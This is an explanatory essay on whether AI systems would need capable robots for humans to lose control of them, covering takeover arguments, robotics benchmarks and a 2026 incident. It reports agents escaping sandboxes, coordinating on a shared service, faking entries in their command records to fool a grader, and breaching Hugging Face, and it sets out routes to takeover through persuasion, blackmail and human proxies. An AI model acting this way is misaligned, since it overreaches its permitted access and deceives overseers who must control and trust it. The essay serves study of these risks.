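# Whether AI Systems Would Need Robots for Humans to Lose Control of Them

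## What losing control means and the argument from weak robotics

AI systems write software, carry out long office tasks and break into computer networks with little human help, but they are still clumsy with objects. Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are hard for computers while chess is easy, describes part of this mismatch. The *robotics gap* is the whole difference between what AI does through a computer and what it does through a robot body. Some commentators argue that this gap protects people because a system without hands cannot seize control of human affairs or keep it. Others reply that such a system could work through people or existing machines, or that people could lose control without any physical act. Much of the disagreement arises because "losing control" covers outcomes that need very different amounts of physical work.

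### Escape, lasting loss of control and extinction

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control scenarios as those in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition's wording, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), was "no clear path to regaining control". The change matters for the robotics question. If people could cut the power to a country's data centres, but doing so would also stop its hospitals and banks, they would still have a clear path to regaining control. One could therefore say that they had not lost control under the older wording, but they may have under the newer one.

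Some definitions are looser. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses nearly the same definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), and neither definition requires the loss to last. The paper concerns an incident that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents needed no robots for the breach, and people halted it. The incident was an *escape*, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control for a time, whether or not they later stop it. The panel declined to predict severe loss of control from the incident, but it found that stopping these agents gives no assurance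 about more capable ones.

*Lasting loss of control* means that people can no longer take back the decisions that matter, though they may still be alive and working. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even irreversible cases need not end in extinction, and could range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. AI systems might cause this by acting to gain power, which is a *takeover*. Or people might hand over one decision after another until they could no longer manage without the systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls that slow handover "passive" loss of control and mostly leaves it out of its chapter on the subject. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, discusses it more. It says that early AI safety writing treated control as a threshold that a capable enough system either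 crosses or does not, but that people can also lose control gradually through drift and dependency.

Extinction is harder to bring about. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation describes working with an engineer and a mathematician to look for any scenario in which AI would conclusively threaten the whole species. They set aside whether an AI system would try and asked only whether it could succeed through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. People are so numerous, adaptable and dispersed that the team judged extinction immensely difficult, though not impossible; a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI system would need four things: extinction as its objective, control over key physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide its actions for long enough, and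 the ability to keep running without human support. People now do most of the physical work needed to operate those systems and to keep AI running.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), expects that a takeover by misaligned AI systems (those whose goals conflict with what people intend) would kill a large fraction of humanity but probably not everyone. He doubts that moderate disagreement about the share killed should change how people respond to the risk. The share matters a good deal for the robotics question, though, because survivors could do physical work that the AI systems would otherwise need robots to do.

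Public debate tends to use the word "doom" for all of this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects probabilities of doom from Elon Musk (around 20%), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (10 to 25%) and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (10 to 20%). It adds that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two people who agree on every fact about robots could therefore still give very different numbers because they define doom differently.

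### Know-how, steering and bodies

Physical competence is the ability to get work done on objects in unpredictable places by directing machines, and it does not include planning that work. It has three parts, and a system can have one without the others.

One obstacle is knowing how to do the job. Manuals contain some of this knowledge, but much of it is *tacit*, meaning that workers have it but nobody has written it down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how large an obstacle this is. Cotra works at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and Lee is a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks stayed, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train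 AI systems on this know-how because automating the work is profitable, and that a generally capable system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Sarah Constantin takes a position between theirs in *Rethinking AI*. She no longer doubts that the AI industry will build minds as intelligent as ours, but she still thinks that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it.

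The system then has to control a body well enough to find the part, grip it without crushing it, and stay upright. Software and hardware both limit this. Cotra suspects that software limits today's humanoid robots more than hardware does. Lee puts more emphasis on hardware, especially the difficulty of matching the human hand, which has many touch sensors and moves precisely.

Finally, there have to be enough robots in the right places, and they have to keep working. As Cotra understands it, manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a prototype with all the abilities of a person and a stock of 100 million to a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. He also doubts that a robot would ever pay for itself if it had to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor.

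The parts improve at different speeds. A software update can improve every compatible robot's know-how and dexterity within a day, but it cannot add a hundred million robots. A system that is weak in one part can also still use the others. For example, a system that understands a turbine but cannot control a robot hand could talk a technician through the repair.

### The protective argument and its critics

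Lee made an early version of the protective argument in a 2014 Vox article, which Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarises. He was responding to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who feared that machines of superhuman intelligence could destroy humanity. Lee wrote that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repair. Robots that could do this work would be so complex that they would need other robots to maintain them, and so on without end. Living things avoid this problem because they grow from cells that copy themselves, he argued, and robots have nothing comparable. He added that nobody could take over the world without thousands of willing helpers, and he saw no reason why a computer would recruit them better than a human scientist could.

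Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, also observes in a recent research note on robotics that current AI systems, however capable, are "bottlenecked by their need for human hands". It sees this as a reason to watch robotics closely, since better robots would remove the bottleneck.

In its strictest form the argument has three premises.

1. Lasting loss of control requires power over the physical world.
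2. An AI system can get that power only through robots it operates.
3. Robots are far from good enough or numerous enough.

So people are safe while the robotics gap lasts.

The word "safe" is too strong even if the premises are true, because they concern only lasting loss of control. They don't rule out an escape, or a disaster that an AI system causes without gaining lasting power from it.

Critics of premise 1 deny that control depends on physical power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists some of the capabilities relevant to loss of control, none of them physical: acting as an autonomous agent, deception, modelling other minds, awareness of its own situation, evading oversight, persuasion, and making copies or variants of itself. A system might gain control by breaking into computers, or people might give it control by delegating decisions to it.

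Defenders of the premise have a good answer to part of this, which is that people can walk into the buildings that house computers and switch them off. A system that faces determined opponents therefore needs physical power to keep its position, even if it needed none to gain it. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), grants that the off switch would make things harder for AI systems. He is not very reassured, though, because human allies could rent servers and buy property on their behalf, and the authorities would see only human owners. The off switch also works only if somebody notices the problem in time, and Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has lagged behind what AI systems can do. A society that has come to depend on the systems may also be able to switch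 them off but find that doing so would do too much harm.

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the best-known attack on premise 2. In Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an excerpt from his book *The Precipice*, he calls the idea that seizing control requires robots "a major misconception (driven by Hollywood and the media)". Without robots a system can produce only words, pictures and sounds, but Ord thinks these are exactly what it needs. He argues that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan were not the strongest men of their times but used words to convince millions of others to win the physical contests for them. An AI system that can "entice or coerce people to do its physical bidding" would not need robots either. He sketches a path in which a system spreads copies of itself across the internet, acquires money, and then gets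 people to work for it through pay, propaganda or blackmail.

Ord and Lee both describe a takeover without robots as depending on large numbers of people. Lee, in 2014, saw this as the obstacle, whereas Ord sees it as the means of takeover. Ord's examples show that a ruler doesn't need great physical strength, but they settle less than he suggests. Those rulers had armies and party organisations behind them and could offer followers a share in the victory, and the examples don't show whether an AI system that can act only through a screen could build anything similar. There is some evidence on this at a small scale. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in a footnote that a few people have come to believe an AI system was sentient and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes.

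Premise 2 has another weakness that doesn't involve persuasion. Cars, drones, factory equipment and weapons already run on software. Karnofsky expects companies and armed forces to connect AI systems to more of them simply because it is useful. He also lists remote operation of existing robots and military equipment among the ways a system without a body could act.

Premise 3 is true today, but Cotra and Lee disagree about how long it will stay true. Self-sufficient AI means AI systems and machines that could maintain and multiply themselves if every human died. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that this will exist within 10 years, and *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) calls 5 to 10 years plausible. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Cotra also warns against treating robots as the only route, because far more intelligent systems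 might direct laboratory work to develop small machines that copy themselves as living things do. Lee suspects that this would take decades too.

### The adversary behind the argument

People who disagree about the premises are often picturing different AI systems. Lee's 2014 article compared the machine's ability to recruit people to that of a human scientist, and the protective argument looks strong against such a machine. Ord had in mind a system vastly more intelligent than humans. Present systems fall somewhere between the two, and their capabilities are changing. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level needed for loss of control, and described sustained autonomous operation as not yet feasible. The Hugging Face breach happened within months of the report.

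A large number of human-level AIs could substitute for a superintelligent one. Karnofsky supposes a system that can do whatever a person working remotely could do. Using cost estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, and assuming that such a system arrives around 2036, he calculates that its developer could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would equal roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He also assumes that the copies would coordinate against humanity, which is a strong assumption. More copies could do more research, earn more money and make more attempts at persuasion, but they would not add any capacity to do physical work directly.

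A system's patience matters at least as much. The systems in Karnofsky's scenario mostly behave well and wait while people, for ordinary commercial reasons, install them throughout the economy and build robots for them. The lag in robotics would only delay such systems. But a system whose goal lapses when its task ends next week has no use for robots that arrive in ten years. It would have to act with the people and machines already available, or not act at all.

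The last variable is whether the system's goals require it to keep running. Coefficient Giving argues that an AI system which harms the people it depends on for maintenance undermines its own survival. This deters only a system that needs to survive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that somebody might deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, and such a system's goals might not depend on what happens to its servers afterwards. Weak robotics would not stop it from doing enormous harm, but would still be an obstacle to causing extinction. According to Vermeer's analysis, the system would have to continue its work after society had begun to collapse, when the people who keep the power on would be dying or gone.

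Coefficient Giving goes further and credits Cotra with the view that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient for any takeover to last. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra ties self-sufficiency more narrowly to extinction, and proposes weaker milestones based on how many people an AI population would still need and how skilled they would have to be. A ruler can depend on the people it controls, and Lee accepts that an AI system could in theory run a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them affordably. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people and doubts they would put up with it.

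## How far robots lag behind software, and why

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers were worse than a one-year-old at perception and movement, even though they could imitate abstract reasoning with relatively little machinery. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that natural selection had millions of years to refine seeing, balancing and grasping, so people do these things without effort and underestimate how much computation they take. Abstract reasoning is a recent addition, and it feels hard because our brains are poorly adapted to it. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought that people are least aware of what their minds do best. This was a problem for programmers in the 1980s, who could write down the rules of chess but not the rules for picking up a cup.

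Nobody has properly tested whether tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for computers, and the reverse. A fair test would draw tasks at random and rate how hard each one is for people and for computers. The existing evidence is a list of striking examples. Few people remark on tasks that are easy for both, such as telling day from night, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's wars, so the examples people remember are mostly the ones that fit the pattern. Some of them no longer fit. Recognising a face used to be a standard example of something only brains could do, and phones now do it. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show when the gap between robots and software will close.

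Forecasters who did give dates have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of missed predictions. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected every household in the country to have a robot by 2020. These misses are a good reason to distrust the next prediction, but measurements still deserve attention, and they changed quickly in the autumn of 2026.

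### Success rates in late 2026

A robot needs software that turns an instruction such as "clean up the spill" into motor movements. In 2022 a Google system called SayCan used a language model to split such a job into steps, but other software had to carry out each step, which turned out to be harder. A year later Google researchers took a language model that could process images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations, until it could output the gripper's position directly. Engineers call this kind of system a vision-language-action model. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) recounts this history and reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model OpenAI released in September 2026, steered robot arms well enough to rank briefly above the specialised models on a benchmark called RoboDojo. But it had to stop for seconds at a time to work out its next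 movement. One doctoral student told Williams that it was "not very useful" yet but had "kind of shocked people".

Its successor took part in a test of whole-body control that November, described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

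Success varied widely by task. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, and every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. But the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts between them, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. This looks much like the pattern Moravec described, except that walking is now one of the easy tasks.

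Models score lower on physical robots. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, has models control a two-armed robot through 16 tasks, with 30 trials of each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of trials on average, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months before. It tied a knot in a rope, and it spread out a T-shirt, a task earlier models had failed in all 143 valid trials. XDOF now expects models to saturate the benchmark soon.

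Google DeepMind reported a much higher figure, 96%, for a much narrower job. The model was Gemini Robotics 2.5, which the company introduced as its most capable vision-language-action model (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid called Apollo 2 worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, picking metal brackets out of bulk bins and putting them into containers in the order the line needed them. A separate model kept track of the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Google DeepMind did not publish the number of trials, their duration or the cycle time, so outsiders cannot tell whether the robot kept up with the line.

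A 96% success rate is also less useful when no one is there to correct the robot's mistakes. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) quotes a reader who commented that the remaining 4% is what counts on an assembly line. If a robot succeeds at each step of a repair 96% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it will finish a 20-step repair 44% of the time and a 50-step repair 13% of the time. In a factory, a worker can step in when the robot fails, but an AI system trying to do without people would need robots that detect and correct their own mistakes.

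The 96% result is not typical of the same model's performance on other tasks. It closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, up from 0% for the earlier baseline, but swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52% of the time. A harder test, Robots' Last Exam, opened to the public on 28 November with ten scenes from real workplaces, including making milk tea, making coffee and working a till. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on manipulation, as 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports.

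These numbers are hard to compare directly with those for software. METR tried in July 2025 by estimating each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. On software and reasoning tests, the best models then had horizons of roughly one to three hours, doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. The horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance software, the comparison's main example from the physical world, grew by only about 0.6 doublings a year. Software horizons have grown a good deal since. Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty when a task involves handling objects. Models that can play a whole tune on a toy piano still fail to put a dish in a rack, which takes a person a few seconds.

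### How fast the scores are rising

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one index. It estimates the odds that each newer system would outscore π0, the best system in the index in October 2024, on the same test. For two years the leading system's odds doubled about every five months. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra's odds are now about 100 to 1.

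Odds of this kind can mislead, because a system can beat an older one nearly every time and still fail most of the tasks. Playground's other numbers are easier to interpret. On five benchmarks that it has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. On the hardest tasks of a benchmark that uses real robots, the top language model finishes one in ten. A single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12 in model fees, but because most attempts fail, each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115.

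Playground calculates that if the pace since September held for another year, the top model would finish nine in ten of those tasks. At the older pace, it would finish about a quarter. The faster projection is based on only three months, and much of the jump came from two models released within eight days of each other. But even at the older pace, the success rate would more than double in a year.

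Speed may be harder to improve. *Robot-Use Agents* attributes the delay between commands to the models' slow thinking and to internet connections, and suggests that both problems can be overcome. A model as large as Astra cannot run on board a robot. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that robots would therefore probably still need a small local model for when the connection drops. He also thinks Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes. In Anthropic's own tests, models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had trained beforehand. This dependence on controllers offers less protection than it might seem to, because an AI system that humans had lost control of could use them too.

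### From a working prototype to wide service

The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, which is within the range Cotra gave. Ordinary industrial robots are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new installations in 2024 and about 4.7 million robots in use. Most are arms that repeat a fixed movement behind a fence and depend on people to bring them parts and clear up when something goes wrong.

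Waymo, the self-driving car company that began as a Google project in 2009, is the best-documented example of how long it can take to get from a prototype to wide service. It first carried a passenger alone on public roads in 2015 and opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee recalls that Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years earlier. People thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%, which means cutting failures a hundredfold, but the time this would take proved very hard to predict. Even now that the technology works, he expects Waymo to need years to build enough cars and get permission to run them.

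Lee also gives the example of Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university campus where they were bringing people lunch. They worked, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. As far as Lee can tell, no technological breakthrough was missing. He suspects that a mixture of reliability engineering, maintenance labour and thin profits held them back.

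The causes of these delays do not all apply equally to general-purpose robots. Self-driving cars can kill strangers on the road, so Waymo had to make its cars very reliable before it could expand at all. A warehouse robot that drops a bracket does much less harm, so its owner can tolerate more failures. Regulation and thin profits also hold companies back, but they might not hold back an AI system that had already taken power. Until it took power, however, the system could use only the robots that companies had found worth building.

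### Data, touch and wear

One explanation for the gap is that robots have had too little training data. Coefficient Giving cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for robotic manipulation train on roughly 1% of the computing power that frontier models in other fields use. Since developers could buy a hundred times more computing power, Coefficient Giving concludes that the constraint appears to be data. Language models learned from the text of the internet, but no comparable record exists of physical work, such as how hard a plumber squeezes a pipe fitting. The 1% figure is limited evidence of a data shortage, because it could also mean that few companies have wanted to spend more so far.

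The success of general models complicates this explanation. In November 2026, language models held the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every dedicated robot system. These models control a robot by writing code, and across 21 of them, coding skill correlated strongly with skill at robot control (a rank correlation of 0.81). Much of their skill at robot control therefore seems to come from training that had nothing to do with robots. The newest leaders control robots better than their coding scores would predict. Playground believes that the labs have started to fine-tune models for robot use, although public results cannot confirm this. If Playground is right, robot data still matters, but the labs needed only months to make large gains with it.

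Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT, dismissed this route in Greengard's *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter?*: "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." As a prediction about benchmarks, this has proved largely wrong, but a simulated contest in October 2026 gives him some support. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading general models beat specialised systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised system at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

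Brooks's main argument, in a 2025 essay on why humanoids won't learn dexterity, is about touch. He points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors and that robots have nothing close. Developers train robots largely on video, which doesn't record what the hand felt. He describes an experiment in which a volunteer took a match from a box and lit it within seconds, then needed about four times as long after researchers numbed her fingertips. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, summarises his view as being that sensors able to collect the right training data hardly exist. She also gives the usual reply, that robots need not copy people. Self-driving cars, for example, have cameras worse than human eyes but compensate with lidar and radar, and a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared.

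Some results suggest that touch matters less than Brooks thinks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he "wildly underestimated" simple grippers guided by vision alone. He had included inserting a key and spreading peanut butter because he thought they would require force sensing. A robot from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras. Engineers trained its model on recordings of someone teleoperating the robot through each task hundreds of times.

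Those were grippers, and hands with fingers do less well. Google DeepMind published success rates for the previous version of its model, Gemini Robotics 2, which humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports:

| Task | Attached to the arm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Precise insertion | Gripper | 90% |
| Sorting tools into kits | Gripper | 79% |
| General picking and placing | Gripper | 74% |
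| Unscrewing a light bulb | Five-fingered hand | 92% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Five-fingered hand | 44% |
| Closing a ziplock bag | Five-fingered hand | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Five-fingered hand | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | Five-fingered hand | 32% |

The table doesn't prove that fingers make performance worse, because the tasks differ and people use fingers for the harder ones. The two light-bulb results are the most informative because they involve the same hand. It can evidently grip and turn a bulb, but screwing one in also requires lining up the thread and noticing when it has caught, which a person does by feel. The failures could therefore come from missing sensors, software that makes poor use of the existing ones, or both.

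Lee attributes the lag to cost, wear and repair, which would hold back even a robot with perfect software. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades in all sorts of conditions, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days. Nobody knows how to manufacture a steel finger that heals from a cut as a human finger does. He adds that for most factory jobs, a simpler machine can already do 90% of the task more cheaply, as long as a person sets the box of parts beside it. Greengard reports that when care homes in Japan tried robots, staff had to look after both the robots and the patients. This increased their workload, and they typically stopped using the machines.

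Prices are falling, at least for simple equipment. *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk* (Plappert, 2026) describes an industrial-grade arm, two cameras and controls for under €5,000, not counting tax or computing. The tabletop system Plappert worked with at OpenAI around 2020 cost roughly ten times as much, and that kind of research took a team of about 20. However, a desk-mounted arm is far simpler than a humanoid that works shifts, and its price is a poor guide to how often it will break.

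### Brains or bodies

Cotra thinks software limits today's humanoid robots more than hardware does, and that the same was true of self-driving cars. People had been driving the same vehicles for a century, so anything a driverless car could not do was due to its sensors and software. Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, allows the same reasoning about robots. If a person can do a task through the robot's cameras and motors and an AI system cannot, the robot's body is good enough for that task and the software is the problem.

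Much of the tabletop evidence supports Cotra's view. Plappert shows an operator using his robot arm to set up a chessboard while watching camera feeds and readings of the robot's state. Physical Intelligence's method also depends on capable hardware, since recording hundreds of demonstrations of key insertion required a gripper that could insert a key. On XDOF's benchmark, the success rate more than doubled in two months because the model changed.

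In the October contest, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to carry it. When the testers told it to grip the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands, though the robot itself had not changed. Memory also made a difference. With a record of its earlier moves, the system put a block into a box in all four layouts, but without that record it succeeded in only two. In the failures, it had already picked up the block but kept repeating the same movement.

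Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that a robot that misunderstands its surroundings can be dangerous as well as clumsy. They tested Claude models in the same everyday situations in text and in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but in the simulation they often misread their surroundings. One small model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate doesn't predict how often it would happen in homes. Because the robot was simulated, the errors came from the software and not from worn motors.

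The teleoperation test is more informative when the operator succeeds than when they fail, because a failure may be due to the robot's hand but also to video delay, clumsy controls or the lack of any sense of touch. In 2024, a research team from Stanford, Columbia and the Toyota Research Institute separated some of these causes by giving people a handheld gripper. People could demonstrate a task several times faster with the gripper than by teleoperating a robot arm, and faster still with their bare hands. Part of the lost speed thus comes from the remote link and part from replacing fingers with two jaws. Brooks's match experiment fits with this, since the volunteer was much slower without feeling in her fingertips but still lit the match.

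Today's robot bodies can therefore do more than today's software gets them to do, at least in slow work at a table. But a demonstration is almost no evidence of endurance. An operator who sets up a chessboard once has not shown that the arm could do it every hour for five years, or do a mechanic's work in a cramped space, and Lee's case rests mainly on that kind of work. Even if Cotra is right about why robots fail today, Lee could be right that robots with better software will still be too fragile and expensive to replace most workers.

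Software limits could protect people for much less time than hardware limits. Better software would improve robots that already exist, so any safety people get from robots' clumsy control could disappear within months. Cotra notes that if software became good enough to control today's robots, AI systems might immediately have many to operate. Wear and cost would still limit those robots, but Lee himself sees ways around some of the hardware problems. He says cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. He also accepts that robots that broke down every week would be good enough for an AI system that needed only a thousand of them, because it could keep repairing or replacing them, but he thinks it would need vastly more.

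## What AI systems can do through software alone

An AI system that acted only through software would not be limited by robot hardware, such as motors that wear out or hands that lack dexterity. To stay beyond its operators' control, it would still have to leave the computing environment they had assigned to it, get computing power and money, run copies of itself elsewhere, and keep some of those copies running once people tried to remove them. AI agents have left their assigned environments many times, but there is much less evidence that any could do the rest.

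### Leaving the assigned environment

Developers train and test agents in *sandboxes*, computing environments meant to have no open connection to the internet or to each other. An agent can escape if the sandbox has a flaw, the agent is skilled enough to find it, and its task gives it a reason to look. The reason is usually mundane. For example, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

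The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also trying to cheat on a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of their behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on behalf of METR and studied about 1,300 transcripts. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which means many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, gave some of them enough budget to run for days, and turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack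 ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate, but all the agents used the same internal service to install software. Late on July 8, an agent with an impossible task worked out that it could leave messages there and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 others were posting, and one reasoned: "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned each other work, set up mailboxes and vetoed each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

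Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the right flag for any task, and they could have submitted the flags for a perfect score. They held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check how they had obtained the flags. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had never set up. Some learned to fake entries in the record of their own commands, and about 7% of the transcripts contained fake entries. The ones investigators found were all small, obvious tests.

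The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, mainly to find information about the grader. About 700 agents joined. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to.

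OpenAI has published its own technical report, which gives the dates on which its staff noticed things. Together with the investigators' chronology, it produces this sequence:

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left each other notes on the shared service and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of the service | On-call staff looked into an alert and advised that they did not need to stop the test |
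| July 4–6 | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline and started a clean version, which erased the messages |
| July 7–8 | Set up new message boards and reached the internet again | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| July 11–13 | Ran code inside Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories | Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 |
| July 13–21 | Broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure, up to July 19 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16; OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, made the connection on July 20 and told the public on July 21 |

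This was plainly a long escape. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but its staff did not know they needed to. The victim shut the agents out six days before OpenAI noticed anything that led it to discover the attack. OpenAI accepts that some earlier signs could have prompted a faster response.

The case is much weaker evidence about lasting power. The agents sent commands and files to other people's machines, but they themselves ran on OpenAI's. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of them stopped at once. The eleven agents that investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators had all stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect that some outside process killed them. The attack had already subsided considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Some of those agents noticed that they had lost access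 and waited for it to return.

The agents' aims were also narrow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, as long as nobody takes it to mean the model had developed malicious goals of its own. Several agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others, and one agreed to an experiment after being asked to accept "permadeath". A system bent on its own survival would be unlikely to do this, although a population of copies can lose members and still pursue a shared aim. The agents also showed little interest in manipulating people. When one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering.

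None of this shows that the same models would not have done more severe harm in other circumstances, a question outside the investigation's agreed scope. OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that they were narrow. The investigators had so much material that they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and they could not rule out that these agents misled them. Cotra, writing for herself on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

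### OpenAI's autumn pause

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused training for two weeks and tightened its monitoring. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run immediately.

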